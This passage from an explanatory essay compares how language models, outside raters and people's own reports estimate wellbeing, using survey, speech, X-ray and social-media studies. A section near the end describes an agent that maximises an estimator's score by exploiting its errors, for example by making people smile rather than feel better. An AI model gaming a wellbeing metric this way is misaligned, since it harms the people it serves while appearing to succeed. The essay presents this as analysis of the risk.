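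All the methods made their largest errors for people who reported a satisfaction of 4 or less, and their smallest for people who reported 6 to 8. Even a method that perfectly estimated the average for each profile would show some of this pattern, since someone who reports a 2 is usually far below others with the same profile. But the pattern was stronger for the language models, so they were least accurate for the people a health service or charity would most want to find.

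### Misjudged causes and flattened countries

The researchers also estimated how much each item in the profile affected the models' predictions, and compared this with its relationship to people's actual answers. The models usually got the direction of each relationship right but misjudged its size. They gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt to run their own lives, and too much to education and to the importance people placed on democracy. An earlier version of the paper, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues' *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), notes that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not give education too much weight.

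The models also overestimated the harm of unemployment and poor health. Healthy people made the same kind of mistake when they imagined life on dialysis, so the models could plausibly have learned it from healthy people's writing. A builder who replaced human raters with these models might keep much of the raters' shared error.

Differences between countries nearly disappeared in the models' predictions. After adjustment for people's circumstances, the countries' average answers ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the United States, although the prompts named each person's country. They missed the high satisfaction that people report in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and most of the low satisfaction in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe.

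Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that the differences between countries are genuine because they recur in repeated surveys. But lasting national habits in how people use rating scales would recur too, so the models may have missed some differences in how people answer as well as in how they live. Such habits are less likely to explain the models' errors about income. Satisfaction rose more steeply with income in less developed countries than elsewhere, but the models predicted nearly the same slope everywhere.

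Telling the model one fact can partly correct such an error. When the researchers told Claude that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to report lower satisfaction than people in most other places, its errors for that region fell substantially, though its predictions remained too high. The added fact also changed its predictions for Latin America, which the researchers hadn't mentioned, so a builder who corrects predictions for one group this way needs reports from other groups to check for side effects.

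### An experiment with invented habits

To find out how the models fill gaps in their knowledge, the researchers invented habits that no real study could have covered. They had another language model write fake research papers claiming, for example, that listening to unicorn voices raises life satisfaction and that having a dinosaur companion lowers it. They gave these papers to the models, then added one habit to each person's profile and asked for a prediction.

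Five more habits lay between the two in meaning, including hearing whispers from fairy friends and keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. The papers did not mention these habits, yet the predictions of GPT, Gemma and LLaMA changed gradually along the series, with habits closer to unicorn voices getting higher scores. A model that had learned only two isolated facts should not show this trend. When the papers claimed the opposite, the trend reversed. Papers on unrelated inventions produced no trend, which rules out a general effect of academic-sounding text. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction, but too weakly to distinguish from those of the control groups.

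Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models rely on similarity of wording rather than on an understanding of concepts, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this. A person who knew only that unicorn voices help and dinosaurs harm might also cautiously guess that fairies help, and the researchers had no human comparison group. The experiment also doesn't show that similar wording caused the error about education.

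People write about living alone in much the same words as they write about loneliness. A wellbeing estimator that gives similar scores to similar descriptions could therefore score a contented widow who lives alone too low, and only reports from people like her would reveal the mistake.

### Too little spread, in roughly the right places

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, September 2026) tested six newer models on 93,901 respondents to the same survey, from 66 countries and territories. Its prompts used the survey's 1-to-10 scale. The earlier prompts had asked for a score from 0 to 10, which may have slightly increased the older models' errors.

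The table shows the spread of this study's scores as the standard deviation of life satisfaction within each income group, averaged over ten groups.

| Source of the scores | Standard deviation | Reduction compared with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | 2.17 | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 55% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 56% |
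| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 60% |

A smaller spread isn't an error in itself. Powdthavee found that ordinary regression also compresses it, as would a perfect estimator of the average. The right amount of compression depends on how much of the variation the profile can explain:

standard deviation of perfect predictions = standard deviation of reports × √(share of variance explained)

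Judging by the regression's error in the earlier study, such profiles explain perhaps a third of the variation in people's answers. The best possible predictions from these profiles would then have about 42% less spread than the answers. On this rough estimate, five of the models compressed the spread too much and Gemini too little. Some of Gemini's wider spread could be random variation, since Powdthavee collected only one prediction per profile and used different settings for some models.

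The error is serious if someone treats the predictions as a simulated population. Suppose satisfaction follows a bell curve centered on 7. About 1 person in 12 would score below 4 with the spread of people's own answers, but only about 1 in 4,000 would with GPT-5.6 Luna's spread. A charity that relied on the model's scores would conclude that almost nobody needed help. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that variation in survey answers is usually what researchers want to study, not a flaw in the measurement.

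The models did better at showing which income groups vary most in life satisfaction. Life satisfaction varies more among people with low incomes than among people with higher incomes. To compare this pattern across sources, Powdthavee divided each income group's standard deviation by the source's average standard deviation. If two groups have standard deviations of 3 and 2, and a model gives them 1.5 and 1, the model has halved the spread but kept the ratio between the groups.

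On this measure, the poorest group's spread was 45% above average in people's answers and 58% above in Claude's predictions. In the seventh of the ten groups, it was 15% below average for people and 17% below for Claude. All six models showed the broad decline with income, though none reproduced the pattern exactly. All six also correctly predicted more spread among unemployed people than among employed people.

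Income itself explained little of this pattern. Powdthavee gave Claude 2,000 profiles, each with every possible income in turn. Higher incomes raised Claude's average prediction but did not steadily reduce the spread. When Powdthavee removed income from the profiles, the spread still declined across people's real income groups by almost the same amount. The pattern evidently comes from the other details in the profiles, perhaps because poorer people's profiles differ more from one another in things like health and hardship.

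A builder could use Claude's predictions to decide how many reports to collect from each group. To estimate two groups' averages equally precisely, the builder has to collect reports in proportion to each group's variance. The poorest group needs about 2.9 times as many reports as the seventh according to people's own answers, and about 3.6 times as many according to Claude's predictions. The predictions are close enough for planning a survey, but not for replacing it.

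### Averages, spreads and individuals

The two survey studies support different conclusions about the three things an estimator might predict. Language models are useful for predicting averages when the relationship is well known. The newer models' average predictions rose by 0.24 to 0.28 points per income group, compared with 0.22 in people's answers. Predicted averages can be badly wrong when the relevant differences are less familiar, as the older models' results for countries show.

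The wording of the request can also shift an average. Powdthavee asked for the answer each person would "most likely" give. That answer can be far from the average, as in the earlier example of people who split between 7 and 1, so a builder who wants the average should ask for it.

To estimate how widely people's answers vary, a builder can ask a model what share of people would give each answer, instead of collecting one prediction per person. Powdthavee cites a 2025 study by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, which found that language models describe a population's answers more accurately than they simulate them.

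Individuals are harder to predict, even with much more information. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia and Sharma (2026) gave language models people's backgrounds and earlier answers from a long-running survey panel, then compared the models' predictions with the same people's later answers. The added information brought the predictions closer to the overall distribution of answers, but the models still had limited ability to predict individuals. They did worst on subjective questions, questions that divided people and rare answers. A wellbeing estimator faces all three difficulties when it has to recognise that one guest is miserable at a party the others are enjoying.

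### Matching the observers or the person

A model can describe a scene much as observers would and still miss how the person in it feels. Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, studied this with people working alongside robots. In their first study, online observers watched 36 videos of people building a bird feeder while a robot handed them objects, and described the emotions the people expressed. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same, and its descriptions had an average similarity of 0.860 to the observers' on a measure that compares the meaning of two texts.

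In the second study, 40 people packed bags of sweets with a different robot, which sometimes stopped too far away as a planned failure. They described their own emotions after each delivery. The similarity between Gemini's descriptions and theirs was 0.693.

Hong and colleagues think the model was better at judging how people looked than how they felt. This is likely, but the two scores are not directly comparable, because the tasks, robots and participants all differed. The similarity measure also depends on more than emotion. In the first study, a list of objects in the scene, with no mention of emotion, scored between 0.77 and 0.79 against the observers' descriptions. Observers tend to mention the scene, while people reporting their own feelings have less reason to, so similarity could fall even when the model names the right emotion. Asking observers to describe the second set of videos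 would show how much of the drop comes from the difference between observing an emotion and feeling it.

The second study also shows why users' approval is weak evidence of accuracy. The robot adapted some of its apologies to the emotion that Gemini detected, and 31 of the 40 participants preferred these to a fixed apology. But Gemini's descriptions of participants' feelings were not significantly more accurate for those 31 than for the other participants, and most people without experience of robots found the apology sincere even when it responded to the wrong emotion.

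Approval from other outsiders has a similar weakness. In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 label the emotions in texts from three datasets. They then showed 59 people the texts on which GPT-4 and the original label differed, without saying which label came from GPT-4. GPT-4's label received 62% of the votes. Its lead was largest for GoEmotions, whose 28 categories give human annotators the most options to keep in mind.

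For two of the datasets, this is good evidence that GPT-4 was the better outside rater. The third, ISEAR, contains people's accounts of events that made them feel one of seven emotions, so the original label came from the writer. GPT-4 matched that label on about three-quarters of the sampled texts. On the rest, the judges preferred GPT-4's label in 61% of votes.

The writers may have felt more than one emotion, and a list of seven emotion words is crude. But the judges, who like GPT-4 had not experienced the events, could only say which label fitted the text better, and in these cases they usually chose GPT-4's label over the writer's. GPT-4 changed anger to sadness in ISEAR 260 times and sadness to anger only 27 times. The Japanese readers similarly missed much of the anger that writers had reported. Mistaking anger for sadness would hardly change a valence score.

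### Classifiers of ChatGPT conversations

Companies can also apply language models to their own users' conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used 25 automated classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness, dependence or seeking support. The classifiers processed more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them, which protects privacy but means no one checked the results by hand.

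The researchers had survey answers from about 400 of the users whose conversations they classified. Users who said they considered ChatGPT a friend tended to be flagged by the classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect emotional use, but the survey mostly asked how people saw ChatGPT, not how good their lives were.

A 28-day trial with 981 participants came closer to testing wellbeing. It measured loneliness with an established questionnaire, and participants who reported more loneliness at the start generally had more conversations that the classifiers flagged. The pattern holds for groups, and Phang and colleagues say they regard the classifiers as descriptive statistics rather than precise readings of single conversations.

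The classifiers also triggered more often on conversations from participants who were assigned personal prompts, such as one about their most treasured memory. Yet after adjustment for time spent, these participants reported less emotional dependence, but more loneliness, than people who chose their own topics. A company that used the classifiers to compare two versions of a chatbot could therefore mistake a change of topic for a change in wellbeing. It would also miss lonely people who use the chatbot only for practical tasks, such as help with spreadsheets.

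Participants in the trial rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt after each day's session, which could give up to about 27,000 first-person reports. A builder with access to these reports and the conversations could run a better test by checking how well a classifier predicts people's feelings on a particular day.

### When a model is better than a crowd

Language models are likely to beat a small crowd when people's errors come mainly from inattention, fatigue or a long list of options. In a comparison using social media posts, five models together recovered more of the writers' emotions than three strangers did. Models should be strongest on common situations that many people have written about, if the description includes the relevant facts. They also cost far less than the £8.40 that CAREBench paid for five outside readings of a story.

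Language models can also help human raters. When Niu and colleagues used GPT-4 to remove unlikely emotions from a list of 30, annotators took 17 seconds per text instead of 25 and agreed with each other more. But the shortened lists left out about 10% of the labels people had chosen from the full list. Some of the extra agreement may therefore have come from hiding the same options from everyone.

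A model could be more accurate than a group of human raters and still be a poor substitute for first-person reports. With the illustrative numbers from earlier, a model whose answers had no random noise but a shared error of 0.9 points would be slightly more accurate than nine human raters, whose typical error was 0.94. Six first-person reports would be more accurate than either, with an error of 0.82.

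As with human raters, the builder would need first-person reports to measure the shared error, since the model and the raters may agree only because they have learned the same mistaken beliefs. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) similarly argues that informal checks on simulated experiment participants may be enough for exploring ideas, but that statistical guarantees require human data to correct for differences between simulated and real answers.

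Pataranutaporn and colleagues go further and call language models neither valid nor ethical substitutes for self-reports. Their evidence on validity comes from small, older models not trained for the task, and a newer model might well predict life satisfaction better than their regression did. But researchers would need people's reports to find that out, and new ones whenever people's lives changed in ways the model's training text didn't cover.

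## What a model learns from each kind of label

A trained model tends to predict the average label for similar situations, so it learns the errors raters share if trained on ratings, and any reporting errors that depend on the situation if trained on reports. The cleanest comparison would be to train identical models on the same situations, one with ratings and one with reports, and test both on new reports. Experiments with speech, X-rays and tweets come close to this, though each also changes something besides the labels.

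### Speech models and speakers' own reports

El-Tawil and colleagues trained models on podcast recordings that outside listeners had rated for valence and activation. The model WavLM received the sound of each segment, while Longformer and ModernBERT received the words. The researchers then tested the models on MuSE's 273 monologues. Observers had rated segments of about 12 seconds, and speakers had rated their own feelings after each monologue, which lasted about two minutes. The table shows how closely the models' predictions agreed with each set of ratings, measured by CCC.

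| Prediction | Agreement with observers | Agreement with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from sound (WavLM) | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Activation from words (Longformer) | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Valence from sound (WavLM) | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Valence from words (Longformer) | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Valence from words (ModernBERT) | 0.64 | 0.31 |

Training on podcast listeners' ratings helped the models predict different observers' ratings in another dataset, so the models had learned something general about how people sound to others. For activation, that training barely helped them predict how the speakers themselves felt. A fast, loud voice probably sounds excited to most listeners, even when the speaker feels calm.

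The two kinds of label disagreed about as much. When El-Tawil and colleagues averaged the observers' ratings over each monologue, the CCC with the speakers' reports was 0.35 for valence and −0.18 for activation. A model that reproduced those averages perfectly would score 0.35 against the speakers' valence reports, and Longformer already scored 0.32. A model can do a little better than its labels by averaging out the raters' random noise, but a more powerful model trained on the same kind of label would probably have gained little here.

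Part of the drop could come from the labels covering different lengths of speech. A speaker who starts cheerfully and ends in tears has to sum up both in one rating, while observers rate each segment separately. But averaging the models' predictions over the segments of a monologue didn't help. The text models scored 0.28 on valence, and WavLM's score for activation stayed near zero.

El-Tawil and colleagues also further trained the podcast models on first-person reports from IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted conversations. The effect on MuSE was mixed. On whole monologues, Longformer's valence score rose from 0.32 to 0.34, ModernBERT's fell from 0.31 to 0.27, and WavLM's fell from 0.26 to 0.04. With predictions averaged over segments, both text models improved from 0.28 to 0.35. The researchers think WavLM learned patterns from acted speech that don't hold for natural speech. This suggests that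 first-person labels can make an estimator worse if they come from situations unlike the ones it is used on.

### Why acted speech gives better results

The podcast models did much better on IEMOCAP. For example, WavLM scored 0.61 for activation against observers' ratings and 0.53 against the speakers' own ratings. Observers and speakers also agreed with each other far more than in MuSE, with a CCC of 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence.

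El-Tawil and colleagues think the main reason is that IEMOCAP's speakers rated themselves while re-watching their recordings. A speaker who felt nervous but sounds confident on the recording may rate herself as calm, especially if she no longer remembers feeling nervous.

The acting probably matters too. Actors try to make an emotion visible and audible, whereas someone describing a real problem may try to hide what they feel. An actor might also report the character's feelings instead of their own. Finally, IEMOCAP's speakers rated short segments, as the observers did, while MuSE's speakers gave one rating for two minutes. Since the datasets differ in all these ways, we can't tell how much each difference contributes. Researchers could isolate the effect of re-watching by having people rate the same monologue twice, once right after speaking and once after watching the recording.

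A good score on IEMOCAP is evidence that a model can predict how people judge recordings of themselves, but weaker evidence that it can predict what they felt while speaking.

### Content that matters to the speaker

Speakers' reported valence was much easier to predict from monologues with personally significant content. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, score each monologue from 1 to 5 for how personally significant its content was to the speaker. The same model predicted the speaker's valence without training on emotion labels for the task. The CCC between its predictions and the speakers' reports in MuSE was 0.8 for monologues scored 5, 0.49 for those scored 4, and nearly zero for those scored 1 or 2. For monologues scored 5, ModernBERT, which was trained only on podcast listeners' ratings, was not significantly worse than gpt-oss-20B.

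It makes sense that outsiders' labels would work better when someone talks about a divorce than about a hypothetical trip. But a language model scored how significant the content was, and the researchers reviewed a random 10% of its scores for obvious errors. The speakers never said how much the content mattered to them. The groups were also small, averaging 55 monologues per level.

A wider spread of feelings could produce the same pattern even if the predictions were no more accurate. Suppose a model's predictions equal the speakers' reports plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The CCC is then 0.33 in a group whose reports have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.89 in a group whose reports have a standard deviation of 2.

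People probably feel better or worse than usual when they talk about things that matter to them. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence in MuSE (0.01), but very happy and very unhappy monologues could both get high significance scores and cancel out. Comparing the mean absolute error at each level would show whether the predictions really improved.

### Knee pain that radiologists' grades miss

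In the speech experiments, models trained only on observers' labels could not learn how speakers' feelings differed from observers' impressions. In one medical example, a model trained on patients' own reports detected something that was missing from the experts' labels.

According to slides hosted by the National Academies, hospitals have plenty of X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays paired with patients' experience of pain are much harder to find. The slides describe a study by Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, who had both X-rays and pain reports for 4,172 people with knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict the pain patients reported in each knee from the X-ray alone, and compared its predictions with a standard 0-to-4 grade that radiologists use for the severity of the disease.

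Black patients reported 10.6 points more pain than other patients on a 100-point scale. Comparing patients with the same grade reduced this gap to 9.7 points, so the grade explained 9% of it. Adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it to 6.1 points, or by 43%. The network's predictions also explained more of the pain gaps between income groups (32%, against 16% for the grade) and between education groups (30%, against 8%).

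As a check on their method, the same researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grade. It explained 87% of the variation in the grade, while the network for pain explained only 16% of the variation in pain. Choosing between the networks by these figures alone would favor the one trained on the grade, even though the radiologists' actual grade explained only 10% of the variation in pain. Predicting the grade more accurately would therefore not have helped much in estimating pain.

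The result suggests that at least part of the racial gap in reported pain comes from the knee. If Black patients only gave higher numbers for the same pain, the X-rays should not explain any of the gap, unless the network had learned to recognise race from them. The researchers tested for this, and the network still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education. It also predicted pain better than the grade did within every group. The remaining 57% of the gap could come from causes outside the knee, damage that the network failed to detect, or differences in how people use the pain scale.

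A wellbeing estimator could gain from reports in the same way. The record of a situation may contain clues that outsiders overlook, like the anger that Japanese readers missed in social media posts. A model can learn to use those clues only if its labels reflect them. The choice of reporters also matters. The network explained about 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did when its training data included no Black patients, and 4.9 times as much on average when the training sets were equally large but diverse.

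The comparison is less close in other respects. Radiologists grade damage to the joint, not how much it hurts, so the grade isn't a third-party rating of pain. Ratings by people who had tried to judge the pain might have done better. The pain network was also trained to predict the grade and other features that radiologists record, so it didn't learn from reports alone. An X-ray can show a physical cause of pain, but two sentences about a party may contain nothing that explains why one guest is miserable.

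### Happy words in unhappy counties

Word lists are a simple way to estimate wellbeing from text, but their estimates can even correlate negatively with the wellbeing people report. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared wellbeing estimates for 1,208 US counties, based on 1.53 billion tweets, with average answers from 1.73 million Gallup phone interviews.

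One method counted words on LIWC's list of positive emotion words. Another used LabMT, for which online raters scored about 10,000 common words from sad to happy. Jaidka and colleagues also tested machine-learning models trained on annotators' labels for sentences, on Facebook users' reports of their own life satisfaction, or directly on the counties' survey answers. This table gives the correlations with the survey answers.

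| Method | Source of the labels | Life satisfaction | Happiness | Worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC positive emotion | A fixed word list | −0.21 | −0.13 | 0.11 |
| LabMT | Raters' scores for words | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Sentence model (WWBP affect) | Annotators' labels for sentences | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Person model | Facebook users' own reports | 0.39 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| County models | Counties' survey answers | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

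Counties whose language LIWC and LabMT scored as happier had lower life satisfaction. Most of this mismatch came from a few very common words. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of LIWC's positive word count, and people used them more in poorer, less happy counties. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that words like "lol" can signal flirting, irony or sympathy as well as amusement. Removing those three words changed LIWC's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13.

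Some unpleasant words were also misleading, because people in richer and more satisfied counties wrote more about taxes and mortgages, which tend to come with an income and a house. Raters who score "love" as happy and "taxes" as unhappy are right about what the words usually mean, but how often people in a county use them also depends on income, age and local habits.

Among 2,321 Facebook users, LIWC's positive score was nearly uninformative about individual wellbeing, with a correlation of 0.04. LabMT didn't show even a weak association in the expected direction. Averaging over a county removes most of the differences between individuals and leaves regional differences in language use, which correlate with wellbeing in the wrong direction. An estimator that seems harmless when tested on individuals, as LIWC does, could therefore mislead someone who uses it to compare places.

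The source of the labels explains only part of the improvement from −0.27 to 0.62. The sentence model learned from outsiders' labels, but its correlations still had the right sign. PERMA, a shorter list of less ambiguous words, also reached 0.22 for life satisfaction. Using Facebook users' reports raised the correlation from the sentence model's 0.29 to 0.39, but made no difference for happiness. The models with the biggest advantage were trained on the counties' own survey answers, the same kind of data used to test them.

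Those county models also show that a model trained on reports learns whatever predicts the answers, whether or not it makes anyone's life better. Life satisfaction correlated at 0.59 with a county's income and education, and most of the links between language and wellbeing shrank considerably once the researchers adjusted for both. The county model for life satisfaction may be useful for finding places where people are struggling, but it would be bad at rating situations, since it might score an evening spent on a tax return higher than an evening with someone you love.

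### Why outsiders' labels are easier to predict

Models often predict outsiders' labels more accurately than first-person reports. Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *MAD*, recorded the brain activity of 18 people as each watched 16 film clips. Fifty outsiders had given each clip an emotion label, and the viewers reported what they felt after watching. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each viewer on ten clips and tested it on the other six. With four emotion options, the classifiers predicted the outsiders' labels with 91% accuracy and the viewers' own reports with 41% accuracy. With only positive, negative and neutral as options, the figures were 89% and 69%.

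Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to outsiders' labels being more consistent, while viewers' reports also depend on factors such as attention and how people regulate their emotions. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because the two kinds of label agreed 89% of the time. With four emotions, the classifiers trained on outsiders' labels predicted those labels incorrectly in 9% of cases. If the labels also differed from the reports on 11% of the test clips, the classifiers must have matched the reports at least 80% of the time. Even if every disagreement between the two kinds of label fell on a test clip, the classifiers would have matched at least 61% of the reports.

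The outsiders' labels were probably the better training labels in this experiment, even for predicting the viewers' reports. With only ten clips per person, a few unusual reports could leave a classifier trained on them with hardly any examples of some emotions. We can't conclude from the 91% score that the outsiders' labels were better, because the classifiers could have scored just as well if the viewers had disagreed with half of those labels. The only evidence that the labels were useful comes from the viewers' reports, which Guo and colleagues also collected.

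In an eye-tracking experiment reported in *Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection* (Seikavandi, Fimland and colleagues, 2025), 73 people watched short clips of actors expressing emotions. After each clip, they rated how positive or negative the actor's emotion seemed and how positive or negative they felt themselves. The best model predicted ratings of the actor's emotion better than ratings of the viewer's own, with average F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.58.

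One of the model's inputs was the emotion that the actor had set out to express. Given only this, a simple classifier already scored 0.73 for the actor and 0.48 for the viewer. Given only the viewers' eye movements, their personality scores and some conditions in the room, a neural network scored 0.40 and 0.41. The actor's apparent valence was therefore easier to predict only because the model had an input that nearly gave away the answer. (Some of the same viewers probably appeared in both training and testing, so all these scores may be too high for new people.)

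A similar thing happens when raters and a model read the same description. The raters' labels can depend only on the description and the raters, while reports also depend on things the description leaves out. To see how much this can matter, take the earlier example, in which average experiences vary between situations with a variance of 4, people in the same situation vary with a variance of 4, and they report without error. Suppose shared rater error varies between situations with a variance of 1, and the builder averages nine ratings per situation, which reduces the raters' noise to a variance of 0.25. Now compare a model that has learned the ratings as well as possible with one that has learned the reports as well as possible:

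share of variation in ratings explained = (4 + 1) / (4 + 1 + 0.25) = 95%

share of variation in reports explained = 4 / (4 + 4) = 50%

The second model predicts people's reports better than the first, with a correlation of 0.71 versus 0.63. The first looks far better until both are tested on the same reports, which is the only fair comparison. Accuracy on V2V likewise measures only how well a model predicts the workers' rankings, not how well it would predict anyone's experience.

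### What happens when an agent maximises the score

Errors matter more when a system uses an estimator to choose between situations. Suppose an agent is planning someone's evening using an estimator that has perfectly learned the average ratings of outsiders. The numbers below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Evening | Average report | Shared rater error | Estimator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
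| Dinner with friends | 7.5 | −0.4 | 7.1 |
| Concert | 7.0 | −0.3 | 6.7 |
| Surprise party | 6.0 | +1.6 | 7.6 |
| Television at home | 5.5 | −0.5 | 5.0 |
| Cleaning the kitchen | 4.0 | −0.4 | 3.6 |

The errors average to zero, and the estimator puts eight of the ten possible pairs in the right order. This 80% accuracy is close to what the best models of 2020 achieved on ETHICS. But the agent picks the surprise party, the only evening that raters overestimate. The estimate for the party is 7.6, and the person gets a 6.0, when dinner would have given them a 7.5.

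This isn't just bad luck in the choice of numbers. A high score can come from a good situation or from an error in its favour, so the situations with the highest scores tend to have both. If the true averages and the errors follow independent bell curves, and the errors average to zero, the expected error is:

expected error = variance of shared error / (variance of averages + variance of shared error) × (score − average score)

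If the error has a variance of 1 and the real differences between situations have a variance of 4, then on average a fifth of a high score's advantage is error. The best-scoring of ten random situations would typically score about 3.4 points above average, with 2.7 points real and 0.7 due to error. With more situations to choose from, both the top score and its expected error rise.

Under these assumptions, a perfect estimator would have found a situation about 3.1 points above average, so the raters' errors leave the person only about 0.3 points worse off. The loss is larger if a few situations have very large errors, because those situations will fill the top of the list. A recommender that chooses from millions of videos is more likely to encounter such situations than an agent choosing among five plans for the evening.

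An agent that can change situations may also create errors in wellbeing estimates. If an estimator judges wellbeing from video, the agent can raise the estimator's score by making people happier or by making them smile more. Guests who feel they have to look cheerful at a party would get high scores while having a bad time. Adding more raters of the same kind would not help, since they would see the same smiles.

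An agent can still exploit a model's errors when the model is trained on first-person reports. If people exaggerate how much they enjoyed weddings, for example, an agent that maximises the model's estimates will favour weddings too much. It may also pursue things that are only correlated with high reports, like the mortgages in counties where people report high satisfaction. Any model trained on limited data also makes other errors, and the agent will exploit those whichever labels the builder used.

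Selection also disfavors situations that outsiders underrate. If an agent used healthy people's guesses about life on dialysis to predict moods and added those moods up over time, it would count every extra year on dialysis as a loss, even though the patients' own moods were pleasant on average.

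## Combining the two kinds of label and testing the result

A builder who suspects that outsiders misjudge life on dialysis can collect patients' reports for some of the cases, measure how far off the ratings are, and use the results to correct the rest. How well this works depends on how the builder chooses those cases and on whether the goal is to correct an average or each individual score.

### Rating every case and collecting reports on some

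A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Write one question about the person in the situation, such as how pleasant their evening was from 0 to 10. Have raters or a language model predict the person's answer in every case.
2. Pick some of the cases at random and ask the people in them the same question.
3. Set part of these reports aside for a final test before analysing any of them.
4. Use the other reports to estimate the gap between ratings and reports, then correct the ratings or retrain the model.
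5. Compare the corrected estimates with the reports set aside.

The random choice matters because the gap between annotator ratings and first-person reports may be different in cases where reports are easy to get. Choosing at random usually takes planning. For example, a builder could ask 10,000 people to describe an evening and have a random 600 of them rate it as well. This may be impossible with old videos or anonymous posts, because the builder can't reach most of the people.

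A builder who cares about a small group can collect reports from more of its members, as long as the builder chooses them at random and reweights the reports when calculating the overall average.

### Recalibrating the scores

Scores are *calibrated* if they match the average report at every level, so that situations scored 7 average 7 in people's reports. The simplest way to calibrate ratings is to fit a straight line to the cases that have both labels:

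corrected score = a + b × rating

Suppose ratings average 6.4 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and reports average 5.7 with a standard deviation of 2.2. The best slope, b, is the correlation between them multiplied by 2.2 / 1.5. With a correlation of 0.69, the slope is 1.01, so the correction mostly subtracts 0.7 from each rating. With a correlation of 0.35, the slope is 0.51, which turns a rating of 9 into a 7.0 and a rating of 3 into a 4.0. Ratings that correlate weakly with reports contain little information about each case, so the line moves them towards the average report.

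A few hundred reports are enough to fit a line, but a line with a positive slope never changes how the situations rank. After recalibration, the agent in the earlier example would still pick the surprise party over the better dinner. A separate correction for parties could fix this, but the builder would have to know that raters misjudge parties and have enough first-person reports about parties.

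### Training one model on both labels

Fine-tuning on reports can change how a model ranks cases by wellbeing. The builder takes a model trained on ratings, or a general language model, and continues training it on reports. The model can then learn which situations raters misjudge and use clues that they overlook. It can also learn patterns that don't hold elsewhere. In the experiment by El-Tawil and colleagues, fine-tuning on acted speech ruined a speech model's valence predictions for natural monologues.

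The results of fine-tuning on very few people can depend on technical details. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19. They fine-tuned a language model on the answers of 74 people and used it to predict the answers of the rest. One version wrote its answer as text, while the other had an extra layer that chose among the possible answers.

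The researchers then compared predicted and actual *discernment*, meaning how much more accurate a person thought the true claims were than the false ones. The correlation was 0.17 for the fine-tuned version that wrote text and 0.37 for the other fine-tuned version. Asking a language model about one claim at a time, without fine-tuning, gave 0.31, which was better than the first version and slightly worse than the second. Choi and colleagues drew only one sample of 74, so another sample might have changed this order.

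Joint training uses both labels at once. The model has one output for the rating and another for the report, and both depend on the same internal features:

loss = error on ratings + w × error on reports

The builder chooses w, and cases without a report count only towards the first term. After training, the builder uses only the output for reports. The builder hopes the model will learn to recognise relevant features, such as an argument or an apology, from the plentiful ratings, and learn how much those features matter to the person from the reports.

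*Automatic Recognition of Self-Reported and Perceived Emotion* (Zhang, Essl and Mower Provost, 2016) compared training models on the two kinds of label separately and jointly. It used 967 short pieces of speech from the IEMOCAP dataset, labeled by both the six actors who spoke them and outside evaluators. With sound and facial movements as inputs, separate models reached an average F1 of 0.574 on the actors' labels, and joint training reached 0.579. When a neural network first learned better features, the scores were 0.578 and 0.588. The overall differences between methods on the actors' labels were not statistically significant.

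Joint training with the learned features had a small but significant advantage when the actor had chosen a single emotion (0.525 against 0.510). When the actor had chosen several, the combined method scored lower than the simplest separate models (0.582 against 0.618). Most of that loss seems to have come from the learned features, since separate models that used them scored only 0.564.

Zhang and colleagues also found that joint training reduced the number of cases in which the model predicted only one of the two labels correctly, but not the number in which it got both wrong. Joint training is helpful when the labels usually match, as in this dataset, where the two sources agreed 88% of the time on whether a given emotion was present. It could be harmful for someone who sounds calm but feels furious, because the model may move its prediction of that person's own report towards what observers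 would say.

### Correcting an average

Someone who wants to know how good a set of evenings was on average doesn't need an accurate score for each one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Here the predictions are ratings, and the measurements are reports:

estimate = average rating of all cases − average of (rating − report) in the cases with reports

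Suppose annotators rate 10,000 evenings, and their ratings average 6.4. For a random 400 of those evenings, people's own reports average 0.7 lower than the ratings. The estimated average report for all 10,000 evenings is then 6.4 − 0.7 = 5.7.

The standard error is the typical error that comes from having only a sample. For this estimate it is:

standard error = √(variance of the gaps / number of reports + variance of the ratings / number of ratings)

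The gap is the difference between the rating and the report in a case. Its variance depends on how closely the two follow each other:

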